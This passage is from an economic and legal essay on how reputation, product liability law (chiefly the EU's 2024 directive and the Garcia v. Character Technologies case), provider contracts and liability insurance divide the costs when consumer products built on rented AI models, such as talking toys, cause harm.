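Before 1998, franchised restaurants scored 0.6 to 0.7 points lower than company-owned ones, after Jin and Leslie adjusted for location and other differences. The county then began giving restaurants grade cards to display in their windows, so customers could judge each restaurant separately, and the gap nearly disappeared. At Burger King, it shrank from 4.89 points to 0.1. Cleaning costs should be similar at franchised and company-owned restaurants in the same chain, so they do not easily explain the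 change.

The free-riding was real but small compared with the average difference of 8.8 points between two inspections of the same restaurant. Before the grade cards, 20 restaurants changed from company ownership to franchises. Free-riding should have lowered their average score, but it rose from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners, whether companies or franchisees, tend to make improvements at first.

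Sharing a name also had a benefit, and it was larger. Company-owned chain restaurants scored about 3.7 points higher than comparable independent ones before the grade cards were introduced. Some chains inspected their own restaurants' hygiene to protect the brand. A shared reputation can therefore improve safety if one company owns the name and can supervise those who use it. A model provider whose name appears on an integrator's product is in a similar position, but while a chain can inspect its kitchens, the provider usually sees only the text that passes through its API.

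### When a product hides its model

A product that does not disclose which AI model it uses protects the model's provider from blame. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about toys. Parents who do not know that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys will not connect them with a Mattel recall, so a manufacturer may gain by keeping its brands separate and announcing a recall under only one brand's name.

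Hiding which model a product uses can shift the damage from a failure onto other companies. If parents learn which model a faulty toy bear used, they can avoid toys built on that model. If they learn only that it used AI, they may avoid all AI toys, including those built on safer models. Toymakers that chose a better model then lose sales, while the provider of the faulty one loses little.

Secrecy also fails when a journalist or consumer group discovers which model a product uses. And an integrator can damage a provider's reputation without using its model. If some of the toys that advertise OpenAI's models use others, OpenAI could be blamed for conversations its models didn't produce. It would have no account to close, so it could prevent that damage only by challenging the false advertising.

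### When customers move to a safer rival

A failure can increase a competitor's sales, as Mattel's recall apparently did for the makers of other Dora toys, so total sales don't measure how much a competitor's reputation has suffered. Suppose ten AI toymakers have 5,000 subscribers each, and one loses all of its customers after an accident. If 2,000 of them switch to the other nine companies in equal numbers, each gains about 222. If each also loses 500 of its own subscribers because they now distrust AI toys, its net loss is about 278. Using only the net loss would understate the effect of distrust by almost half.

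The 222 new subscribers are an ordinary gain from competition. If buyers choose their new toy because it is safer, such gains also give companies a reason to test, since a careful company profits from its rivals' accidents. Buyers are then partly judging each company separately, and the reputation is no longer fully shared. If buyers choose the next cheapest bear, a careless company gains as much as a careful one.

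### When one provider bears most of the damage

A provider with a larger market share bears more of the damage from a scandal it could have prevented. If a scandal costs the companies that supply models for AI toys $1 million in profit, divided by market share, a provider with 60% of the market loses $600,000 and one with 5% loses $50,000. The larger provider has twelve times the financial incentive to prevent the scandal, and less of the damage falls on its competitors. The restaurant study gives this some support. Before the grade cards, chains with more restaurants in Los Angeles had better hygiene, which is consistent with larger chains having more to lose locally from one dirty restaurant.

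A large market share does not always mean a large loss, however. Mattel was the largest company in its market and had 12 recalls, yet it lost less than average because customers could switch to its other toys. A provider that earns most of its money from office software might also lose little from a toy scandal. Its share of the toy market matters only if that market is worth a lot to it or a scandal there would seriously hurt its business elsewhere.

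Even if a provider bore all the reputational damage, it would not bear the harm to a child or a neighbour. The integrator could still harm the provider without compensating it. FoloToy could have prevented much of the bad publicity about OpenAI, whatever OpenAI's size.

### When providers have a reason to police integrators

A provider that risks being blamed for integrators' accidents can make the integrators safer or make it harder for the public to connect it with them. Suppose a provider can spend $5,000 a year inspecting the invented company's test results, which forces the company to test and cuts its yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If the public connects the provider with an accident, the provider loses $500,000 in profit. After an accident, the chance of that connection is 90% if the provider's name is on the product and 20% if it is not. The table shows the provider's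 expected yearly cost, excluding any API fees it would lose if the company closed.

| | Name on the product | Name off the product |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections | $22,500 | $5,000 |
| Inspections | $9,500 | $6,000 |

If the provider's name is on the product, the provider is better off inspecting than not inspecting. But removing its name and not inspecting costs it $4,500 a year less than that, and raises the expected harm from accidents from $50,000 to $250,000 a year.

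If the advertising value of having its name on the product brought the provider more than $4,500 a year in extra profit, the provider would do better to keep the name there and inspect integrators than to hide it. Inspections also save the provider more than they cost when outsiders have more than a 25% chance of connecting an unnamed provider with an accident. Consumer groups that find out which model a product uses can therefore give its provider a reason to inspect integrators, even when the product doesn't display the provider's name.

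A provider also has little reason to inspect integrators unless it can change what they do. If inspections cut the chance of an accident only from 5% to 4.5%, they would save a provider with its name on the product $2,250 a year, which is less than they cost. The provider would then have a reason to remove its name instead of inspecting. Providers have less reason to prevent damage to the reputation of AI as a whole than damage to their own names, because each pays the full cost of its inspections while all of them share the benefit.

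Fear for its reputation also gives a provider more reason to prevent failures that make the news than failures that do the most harm. In the toy study, a recall that drew more than 100 newspaper articles in the following month cut the maker's sales of that type of toy by about 35%, while recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect. All the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so something else about Mattel could explain part of the difference. But a provider that expected the same pattern would have a strong reason to stop a teddy bear from talking about sex, and much less reason to look for a companion app that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts in conversations no journalist will read.

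## Who pays when a product built on a rented model does harm

Fear of bad publicity makes a company careful only about failures that people hear about and connect with it. A court can make it pay for other failures too, if the victim knows whom to sue and can prove the case, and the defendant has enough money to pay. Suppose again that a child follows a talking bear's instructions for lighting a match, and the fire spreads to the flat next door. The neighbour could sue the integrator that sold the bear, and perhaps the provider whose model generated the instructions.

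### The claim against the integrator

The neighbour can argue that the integrator was negligent or that its product was defective. To prove negligence, the neighbour must show that the integrator owed other people a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the fire. Evidence that it skipped safety tests would help. Product liability is usually strict, so the neighbour must prove that a defect in the bear caused the fire, but not that the integrator was careless. In the United States the two claims overlap, because many courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

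Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The European Union settled this in its new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud and mentions AI systems by name. A May 2026 correction to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made the new rules start a day earlier, so they apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by that date stay under the 1985 law, although a later software update that makes them substantially more dangerous could bring them under the new one.

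Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Courts must consider how people, including children, will foreseeably use the product. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a line in the manual saying that AI makes mistakes would not protect the toymaker. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the bear's exact words would not help either. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

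The toymaker might still argue that instructions for lighting a match are information, like a page in a camping guide. The directive says that information is not a product, and it excludes the contents of media files and e-books. The neighbour could reply that the fault lies in the design of a toy that gives such instructions to a four-year-old. The neighbour's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the directive to a chatbot.

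An American court made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became heavily attached to chatbot characters on the Character.AI app and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. It also found that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, which is enough for a duty of care in Florida.

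The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment, but the court said it was not prepared to hold that they were speech "at this stage". In all of these rulings, the court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case early. The rulings show which claims a victim may bring, but don't establish that any defendant did wrong.

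### When the integrator has no money or is abroad

A victim who wins a claim against the integrator may recover little. If the invented company caused $5 million of harm, it could pay only $200,000, and a stricter liability rule would not change that. The directive lets EU countries set up funds, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent or have closed, but it doesn't require them to.

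The directive does much more about companies outside the EU. If a toymaker in Singapore sells bears in France, the neighbour can also sue whoever imported them or the toymaker's official representative in the EU. If neither exists, the neighbour can sue a fulfilment company, meaning one that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and posting the goods. If the neighbour cannot identify any of these, the shop that sold the bear becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as the shop, but only if it presents the bear in a way that makes an average buyer think the marketplace or someone under its control is the seller.

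These rules fit physical goods better than apps. No company has to store or ship an app, so if a foreign developer sells subscriptions through its own website, the victim may have no European company to sue except, perhaps, the model's provider.

### The claim against the provider

The provider has money, but it didn't design the bear. Courts have dealt with similar disputes for decades, over car seats, tyres and other parts that one company makes and another builds into a product. The usual rule in the United States comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law. It makes a component's supplier liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating a sound component into the product and the integration created the defect. Otherwise the supplier owes the victim nothing, because a company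 that sells small motors, for example, can't be expected to inspect every machine that contains one.

Garcia used this rule against Google. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", where both founders had worked, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised computing that Google's cloud business supplied. The court accepted that these allegations, if true, would make Google liable as a component maker, but said that merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. It contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which a court found that a manufacturer that designed seats together with a carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

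The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the harm. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Routine services that anyone can buy do not count as substantial help, but on the facts alleged, Google's services did because Google had tailored them to one customer's needs.

Google disputes the allegations. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said that Google did not design or run the app or make any of its components. Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so the court will not decide whether Google's part in the app was large enough to make it liable.

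The ruling probably has little bearing on an ordinary integrator. Character.AI grew out of work at Google, which later licensed the company's technology and hired back key engineers (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman's blog). A toymaker that opens an account online and pays the published price has no such history with its provider. The provider's service looks much more like a routine one, and the neighbour would have to prove that the model itself was defective.

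A general-purpose model would be hard to call defective. The provider could say that the model works as intended for adults, that its rules tell integrators to protect minors, and that explaining how to light a match is harmless in most settings. A model that drifts into sexual talk with someone it has good reason to think is a child is easier to call defective, because the failure would occur in almost any product built on it.

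These American rules also give a provider some reason to avoid close involvement in its customers' products. If its engineers help a toymaker design filters, the toy becomes safer, but their help is also evidence that the provider took part in the integration. If the provider reads conversation logs and finds a dangerous pattern, it may then have the knowledge that an aiding-and-abetting claim requires. The car-seat case suggests that ordinary cooperation is legally safe, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a provider to offer general tools and avoid looking closely at any one product.

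#### The component rule in Europe

The EU directive protects victims better. A component can be intangible, and the term includes any digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive gives the example of a voice assistant, which is close to the service a toymaker rents for a talking bear. If the toymaker builds a defective component into the bear, the toymaker and the component's maker are jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can demand the whole sum from either. A provider that paid the victim would then have to recover what it could from the toymaker.

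A provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the toymaker's instructions. The second defence was presumably meant for a factory that follows a customer's drawings. But an integrator such as the toymaker also sends the model written instructions, in the system prompt, with every request. A provider could argue that a prompt to agree with whatever the user says is such an instruction. Courts will have to decide whether the defence covers system prompts.

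The directive also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business. If a toymaker puts such a model in a toy bear, the toymaker is liable for the model's defects and the model's developers are not.

### Losses that stay with the victim

Even a defendant who is rich, local and clearly at fault does not have to pay for every kind of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction of private data. It compensates people, not companies, so the neighbour could claim for burnt furniture, but a firm that owned the building could not claim for the damage to it. People also cannot claim for property used only for work, such as a dentist's equipment.

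The law doesn't treat lost money by itself as damage. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

The directive also doesn't cover privacy violations or discrimination. It covers data that a product destroys but not data that it exposes, so the millions of people whose conversations leaked from Chat & Ask AI would have no claim under it, though they might have one under data protection law. To claim under the directive, a child who was frightened by a toy or exposed to sexual talk from it would have to show a medically recognised harm.

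The next table shows how the directive would divide $5 million of harm caused by the invented company if it had no insurance and its victims won every claim they could bring.

| | Company pays | Provider pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company's own design was at fault | $200,000 | $0 | $4.8 million |
| The model was defective | $200,000 | $4.8 million | $0 |
| The losses are of a kind the directive excludes | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

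How much compensation the victims get depends almost entirely on whether the model, which they have never seen, was defective. In the second row, the provider pays $4.8 million even if the company's carelessness contributed far more to the accident than the model did.

### Proving what happened

A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be very difficult with a chatbot. The same question may produce a different answer the next day, and the company may have changed the model since the accident. If the integrator kept no logs, there may be no record of what the bear said. The neighbour might not even know which provider to sue, because outsiders may be unable to find out which model a toy uses, as the Kumma affair showed.

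The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form that a layperson can follow. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example and says that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can still try to disprove the defect or its link to the damage.

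A victim has three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, which company is responsible. This matters when a toymaker conceals its provider. But the directive doesn't set rules for obtaining evidence from third parties, so a neighbour who sues only the toymaker may need national law to get the provider's records.

A defendant can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence is unlikely to help a toymaker whose product fails a test that a consumer group can run in an afternoon. It may help more when a failure appears only after months of conversation with one user.

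Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The model's provider and the company that built on it can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault. The injured person therefore has the same burden of proof as before.

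### The gap left by the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, having concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The Product Liability Directive now offers similar help, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. People who lose money or suffer discrimination have to rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

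Some politicians want the proposal back. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act is a safety regulation that can lead to fines, but those fines do not compensate people who are harmed, such as the neighbour whose flat has to be rebuilt.

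### Laws that are late or aimed elsewhere

Governments must turn a directive into national law, and many are late. By about September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which was published in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

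Austria's delay matters because a private person usually can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Until Austria acts, a victim there would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

National versions will differ in places, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland will still not let companies argue in their defence that science could not have revealed the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also let courts presume a defect when proof is difficult, while the directive requires "excessive" difficulty. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for lawyers defending companies, expect victims to look for the country where the rules most favour their claim.

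The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue both the companies that develop them and the companies that deploy them. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability to a deployer, and require foreign developers to name a US agent to accept lawsuits on their behalf. None of these provisions would give a small integrator more money to pay damages.

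New York, California and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but the main requirements apply to the large developers that train these models, not to a ten-person toymaker that rents one.

### What the contract with the provider changes

To use a model, an integrator has to accept the provider's terms, which divide losses between the two companies in advance. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers in 2025 limited each provider's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Google's general API terms used a six-month period. For the invented company, which pays $900,000 a year in API fees, these limits would be $900,000 and $450,000.

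Such a limit doesn't bind the neighbour, who didn't sign the contract. In the EU, the directive forbids companies to use a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person. The limit matters when the integrator pays the victims and then tries to recover the money from the provider. A larger integrator might be able to pay the full $5 million for an accident caused by a defective model. If its contract limits recovery to $900,000 and national law upholds that limit, the integrator bears $4.1 million of a loss that the provider could have prevented, and the provider has too little reason to be careful.

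Contracts also contain indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses. OpenAI's 2025 business terms made customers cover claims that others brought against OpenAI over the customers' applications. In return, OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed copyright or other intellectual property. If a customer's application caused a fire in someone's flat, the customer would have to cover any resulting claim against OpenAI, and OpenAI's promise would not apply.

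An indemnity is worth no more than the company that gives it can pay. If victims recovered $5 million from the provider, the invented company could reimburse at most $200,000. If the victims had already taken that $200,000 from the company, the indemnity would be worth nothing. Indemnities from small integrators therefore can't protect a provider from large claims, so if the law makes the provider liable, it has a reason to care about the integrators' safety.

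The directive makes one exception to protect small software companies. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover its losses from that company. This would help a ten-person firm that writes a chat program for a large toy brand, but not a ten-person toymaker that rents a model from a large company, because the toymaker makes the finished product, not the software component.

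### Making the provider pay the shortfall

The first row of the table above, in which victims bear $4.8 million, is the one case the component rules do not fix. Residual liability would fix it by making the integrator pay as much as it could and the provider pay the rest, even if the provider's model was not defective.

The economic argument for such a rule comes from *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005), which considers a manufacturer whose customers may injure third parties while using its product. If the customers can pay for the harm they do, the manufacturer should not be liable, because the customers already have a reason to be careful and to pay more for a safer product. If the customers can't pay in full and are otherwise alike, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer cover the shortfall. The manufacturer then has a reason to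 make the product safer, and the product's price rises to reflect the harm that customers can't pay for. An integrator is in the customer's position, since it uses the provider's model in a way that can injure others.

For the invented company, the shortfall is $4.8 million. With a 5% yearly chance of an accident, the provider would expect to pay $240,000 a year. Testing the product would cut the chance to 1% and the provider's expected cost to $48,000. The company skipped the testing because it cost $60,000 and would save the company only $8,000, but it would also save the provider $192,000.

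The provider could get the company to test by cutting its API fees by $52,000 a year, slightly under 6%, in exchange for proof of testing. The company would be as well off as before, counting its own lower risk, and the provider would be $140,000 better off. Requiring testing without the fee cut would turn the company's $20,000 profit into a loss, and it would have to close or raise its price.

Over time, providers would add their expected liability to their fees. The next table shows the lowest monthly price at which the company could then cover its costs if it kept its 5,000 subscribers. The prices leave out the company's own risk of losing $200,000, which would add a few cents.

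| Per subscriber a month | Untested | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| API fees and other costs | $19.67 | $19.67 |
| Testing | $0 | $1.00 |
| Provider's expected liability | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| **Lowest price with residual liability** | **$23.67** | **$21.47** |
| Lowest price without it | $19.67 | $20.67 |

A careless company can undercut a careful one by $1 without residual liability, but with it the careful company is $2.20 cheaper. This works even if subscribers know nothing about testing, because the provider's fees reflect the risk that subscribers can't see.

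The rule could work even if many victims never win compensation. If victims recovered their losses only a third of the time, testing would save the two companies together about $67,000 a year, slightly more than it costs.

### When the provider cannot tell who tests

This works only if the provider can tell careful companies from careless ones and charge them differently. If half of its integrators test and it can't tell which, it will charge all of them the average, $2.40 per subscriber a month. The careful company then has costs of $23.07 and the careless one $22.07, so the careless company is again a dollar cheaper. The careful company also pays $1.60 a month towards accidents that other companies cause. Companies would gradually stop testing, and the fee would rise towards $4.

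A provider can ask for test results, but these may be unreliable, because an integrator could copy a report from another product or run tests it knows it will pass. If checking the hypothetical company costs $5,000 a year, testing and checking together cost $65,000 a year. This is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 3.7% or less. A superficial test taken only to satisfy the provider might not achieve that.

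Residual liability would give even a provider that can't verify anything a reason to make its model safer in every product, for example by having it treat any user who sounds like a child as a child. It could therefore reduce accidents even where it fails to make integrators test, although the models of how companies share safety work suggest that some integrators would then do less of that work themselves.

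Hay and Spier point out that differences in wealth cause a similar problem. An integrator with $10 million in assets can pay for the whole accident itself, leaving no shortfall for the provider to cover. If the provider charges everyone the same fee, this integrator pays for its own accidents and part of those of poorer companies. Hay and Spier conclude that when customers differ in this way, it may be more efficient not to hold the manufacturer liable. A provider can reduce the distortion by charging lower fees to integrators that prove they have money or insurance, which is probably easier to check than the quality of their tests.

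### Higher prices and lost access

Some integrators would lose access to models. Suppose the provider keeps a fifth of the invented company's API fees as profit, or $180,000 a year. If the company didn't test its product, the provider would face an expected cost of $240,000 and lose money by serving it, but it would still make money if the company tested. Refusing the untested product makes sense if the harm it does exceeds its value to users. But the provider knows what the account earns, not what the product is worth to users, so it may also refuse one that they would miss badly, such as a cheap reading tutor.

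The smallest accounts are the most vulnerable because no provider will spend $5,000 inspecting a student who pays it $200 a year. A provider might close such accounts or limit them to a very cautious version of the model. A law could exempt small accounts, but a careless company might then split its business into many of them to qualify.

Higher prices are a weaker objection than they seem. The tested product's price rises by 80 cents because the provider now pays for harm that victims used to bear. If the victims are subscribers, their compensation, before lawyers' fees, is on average about equal to what they pay in higher prices. Those fees can be large, which is a disadvantage of any rule that sends more disputes to court.

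### Whether integrators would become less careful

An integrator might take less care if it knew that a rich provider would pay its victims. This danger depends on who pays first. An integrator with the same product and $2 million in assets saves $80,000 a year by testing, so it tests without any pressure from the provider. If victims could collect everything from the provider, and the provider never tried to recover the money, this integrator would have nothing at stake and would stop testing. Under residual liability, it loses its own $2 million before the provider pays anything, so it continues to test.

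European law is in between. A victim can collect the whole sum from the maker of a defective component, here the model provider, which may then seek repayment from the toymaker. If the provider always does so, the toymaker's incentives don't change. If the provider decides that suing a small company abroad for $200,000 isn't worth the legal fees, the toymaker doesn't pay even the part of the damage it could have afforded.

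### Moving the risk to smaller companies

Stricter liability can also change which companies do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied American industries whose workers were exposed to carcinogens. Large companies had become more likely to be sued over work-related illnesses, and they could avoid some of this liability by leaving the hazardous work to small companies with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

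This is a rough estimate, and other economic changes in those years may also have favoured small companies. Cancer can take decades to appear, by which time a small company may have closed, whereas the harm is immediate when a child burns down a flat. The AI harms most like those in the study are slow, such as the effects of talking to a companion app for years.

A large toy brand that feared lawsuits over talking bears could likewise leave the business to companies with ten employees. Making only integrators liable would encourage this, because the small companies could charge less than a brand that expects to pay its victims in full. The EU directive blocks the easiest version, in which the brand hires a small company to make the bear and then sells it under the brand's name. Anyone who presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on a product is liable as the manufacturer.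 To avoid that liability, the brand would have to leave its name off the bear, and the name may be worth more than the liability.

Residual liability removes much of the advantage of being small, because the provider pays the damages the integrator can't and passes that cost on in its fees. But this works only if the provider can pay. An integrator that fails a provider's checks could rent an open model from a small hosting company with few assets, or download one and run it itself. If the downloaded model's developers gave it away outside any business, the neighbour would again have only the integrator to sue.

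## Whether insurance can correct the incentives

A liability insurer pays the victims when its customer causes an accident, so a neighbour with a burnt flat could receive full compensation even if the toymaker had almost no money. Insurance could also make the toymaker more careful, because an insurer has a reason to charge more for a dangerous product than for a safe one.

A fair premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay. For the invented company, whose accident would do $5 million of harm, full cover would cost $250,000 a year without product testing and $50,000 with it. Testing costs $60,000, so it would cut the insured company's total yearly bill from $250,000 to $110,000.

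### Why the company would not buy insurance

Without insurance, the company can lose only its $200,000 of assets. At a 5% yearly chance of an accident, it expects to lose $10,000 a year, so even the cheaper insured option costs eleven times as much. About 96% of the premium would cover harm that the company would otherwise never pay for. Shavell showed in 1986 that a risk-neutral owner whose assets are worth less than the possible harm buys no insurance. A risk-averse owner buys it only if the business has enough assets to be worth protecting.

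A smaller policy would not help the company either. If the company bought $1 million of cover, the victims of a $5 million accident would take both the $1 million and the company's $200,000, so the owners would have paid for a policy that protected only other people.

Many small companies buy liability insurance because it covers legal fees and smaller accidents, and because some business customers require it. But a company has no financial reason to insure against an accident that would cause several times more damage than it could pay for.

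### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A government could require the company to have insurance, or a minimum amount of assets, before it sells its product. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules. Under the usual form of compulsory insurance, a company's coverage and assets together must reach a set amount, so a company with enough assets need not insure.

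The table shows the invented company's expected annual cost under different requirements. This cost is the sum of testing, a fair premium and the expected loss of the company's own assets.

| Required cover and assets | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $62,000 |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| $5 million | $250,000 | $110,000 |

Any insurance requirement above $1.5 million would make testing the cheaper choice, if the insurer knew whether the company tested. A government could therefore get the company to test without making it insure the whole $5 million. But under a $2 million requirement, the victims of an accident would still bear $3 million of the harm.

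Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works better than a minimum asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful each customer is. An asset requirement keeps out the poorest companies, which have the least reason to be careful, but it gives the remaining companies no new reason to test. It also keeps out companies that could afford a fair premium. To hold $1.5 million, the invented company would need another $1.3 million from investors. If they wanted a 20% return, that would cost $260,000 a year, minus whatever the company earned on the money.

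If insurers can't observe how careful a company is, compulsory insurance may be the worse rule. Testing then doesn't lower the company's premium, and paying the premium leaves the company with less to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 pays $30,000 for a policy too small to prevent bankruptcy, leaving only $170,000 at stake. Compulsory insurance could still discourage companies from selling products that do more harm than good, but those that stayed in business would be less careful.

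Shavell also argues that these requirements tend to do more harm than good when a company endangers only its own customers. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, which already gives the company a reason to reduce it. This argument hardly applies to talking toys, because parents can't judge the risk, and it doesn't apply to neighbours at all.

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, instead study care that makes an accident less harmful, such as storing fewer private conversations that an app could leak. They find that in this case, the best policy can be a complete ban on people who couldn't pay for the harm.

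### Whether small companies should have to close

The hypothetical company earns only $20,000 a year, so it could not pay for testing and full insurance without raising its price from $20 a month. With full insurance, it would have to charge $21.50 to cover its costs if it tested and $23.83 if it didn't. These prices are almost the same as under residual liability, where the provider acts as the insurer and recovers the cost through its fees.

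If subscribers would pay no more than $21 a month, the company would have to close. Leaving aside the provider's profit on its fees, this is the right result if the product is worth only $21 to them, because each subscription costs $21.50 a month including the expected harm. The company could stay open before only because its victims bore part of that cost. A worthwhile business that is short of cash may not have to close, because, as Shavell points out, it may be able to borrow against its future earnings to pay the premium.

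But the price a company can charge may understate what its product is worth. Suppose half the subscribers would pay up to $26 a month and the other half only $20. Together they value the product at $1.38 million a year, and with testing and full insurance it costs $1.29 million. At $20, the company loses $90,000 a year. At $26, it keeps only half its subscribers and loses about $35,000 a year, even if its premium also halves. Unless it can charge the two groups different prices, it will close even though its product is worth more than it costs.

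Real premiums are also higher than fair ones. Shavell assumes that insurers have no administrative costs, but he cites a survey in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid in the American liability system. If an insurer needed 40 cents of every premium dollar for staff, inspections and profit, the tested company would pay about $83,000 for full cover and have to charge $22.06 a month. A reading tutor worth $21.80 a month to each subscriber would then close because of the cost of running the insurance.

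### How insurers are excluding AI

Compulsory insurance also requires insurers who are willing to sell it. Until recently, a small American company often had some cover for AI accidents without asking for it. Commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people or damages their property, did not mention AI and so did not exclude it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Silent cover gives a company no reason to test, because insurers set the price without considering AI.

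In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The table is based on the descriptions in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| ISO form | Harm it excludes | Would it exclude a fire caused by a talking bear's advice? |
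|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | Yes |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | No |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work | Yes |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, which plainly includes the model behind a talking bear. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an even broader exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because the victim's lawyer alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the accident.

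That warning comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report recommends licensed organisations that would check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the report, also promotes them.

State regulators have mostly let insurers adopt such exclusions. They approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to a widely quoted figure from The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, which CSIS dates to 23 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* also credits The Information, and adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

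The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies or customers, so it doesn't show how many integrators have lost cover. An insurer with approval for an exclusion might not apply it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects insurers to begin using the exclusions soon. ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed in July that it was considering another set of exclusions for AI agents.

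An exclusion that ended silent cover would hardly change the hypothetical company's decision about testing. With or without a $1 million policy, a $5 million accident would take all its assets, so testing would still save it only $8,000 a year. But the victims would receive $1 million less. The only accidents the company would have a new reason to prevent are smaller ones, which the policy would have paid for in full.

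### Sellers and users of AI

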